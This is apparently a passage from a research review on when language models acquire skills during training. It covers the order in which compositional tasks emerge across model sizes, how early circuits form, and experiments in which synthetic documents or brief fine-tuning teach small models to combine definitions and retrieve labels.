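The order in which abilities appear depends partly on how many simpler abilities each one combines. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested 91 tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including tasks that combine simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models usually learned the combined tasks after their components. They learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last.

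Abilities appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but at different token counts. A small model may therefore be a better guide to the order of late abilities than to their timing. The order was consistent only when the researchers used a fixed accuracy threshold rather than a fraction of each model's best score.

But a circuit with many parts can form early. The IOI circuit has 26 heads in GPT-2 small, yet Pythia models begin to perform the task within a few billion tokens. By contrast, OLMo-2 7B had learned both endings more than a trillion tokens before it could combine them better than chance.

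How often a skill helps predict the training text seems to matter more. Induction helps wherever text repeats, but few ordinary documents define new endings and then require combining them. None of these studies counted how often such passages occur, but Yang and colleagues tested the effect of adding them by continuing to train SmolLM2 1.7B on its usual kind of text, with 3% replaced by synthetic documents that define endings and require combining them. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic, the model wrote the missing form on 56% of prompts, up from almost none.

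The model learned to apply definitions only when the training text required it. When trained on natural passages that define a term and use it later, the model still copied the closest example.

Gao and Gao found a similar dependence on training data in a transformer with only 3.4 million parameters, trained from scratch on a simplified label task. The parts that store and retrieve labels formed with every kind of training data they examined. The gate formed only when the right answer was unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, so that retrieving a label there did not help. With this data, four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

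These experiments also show that small models have enough capacity for such skills. Pythia 1.4B, which never learned to combine endings in pretraining, scored above chance after 10 to 20 steps of training directly on the task, using at most 640 prompts. A model with 360 million parameters also learned the skill from synthetic documents. But the trained skill may be narrower than the one larger models acquire in pretraining. When Yang and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the synthetic documents, the gains did not carry over to other tests of combining rules.

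Limited capacity could still matter when many skills compete for it, as in the quantization model. This would explain why OLMo-2 1B never learns to retrieve labels by class, and why a little extra training can teach a small model a skill it otherwise lacks. It does not explain why OLMo-2 1B starts withholding labels so much later than the 7B model, because in that theory size does not affect when a model learns a skill.

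Training OLMo-2 models of both sizes with different shares of label exercises would help separate these effects. If the 1B model needs a larger share to learn retrieval at all, competition for capacity is a plausible cause. If both models learn it with the same share but the smaller one always takes more tokens, size affects the speed of learning directly.
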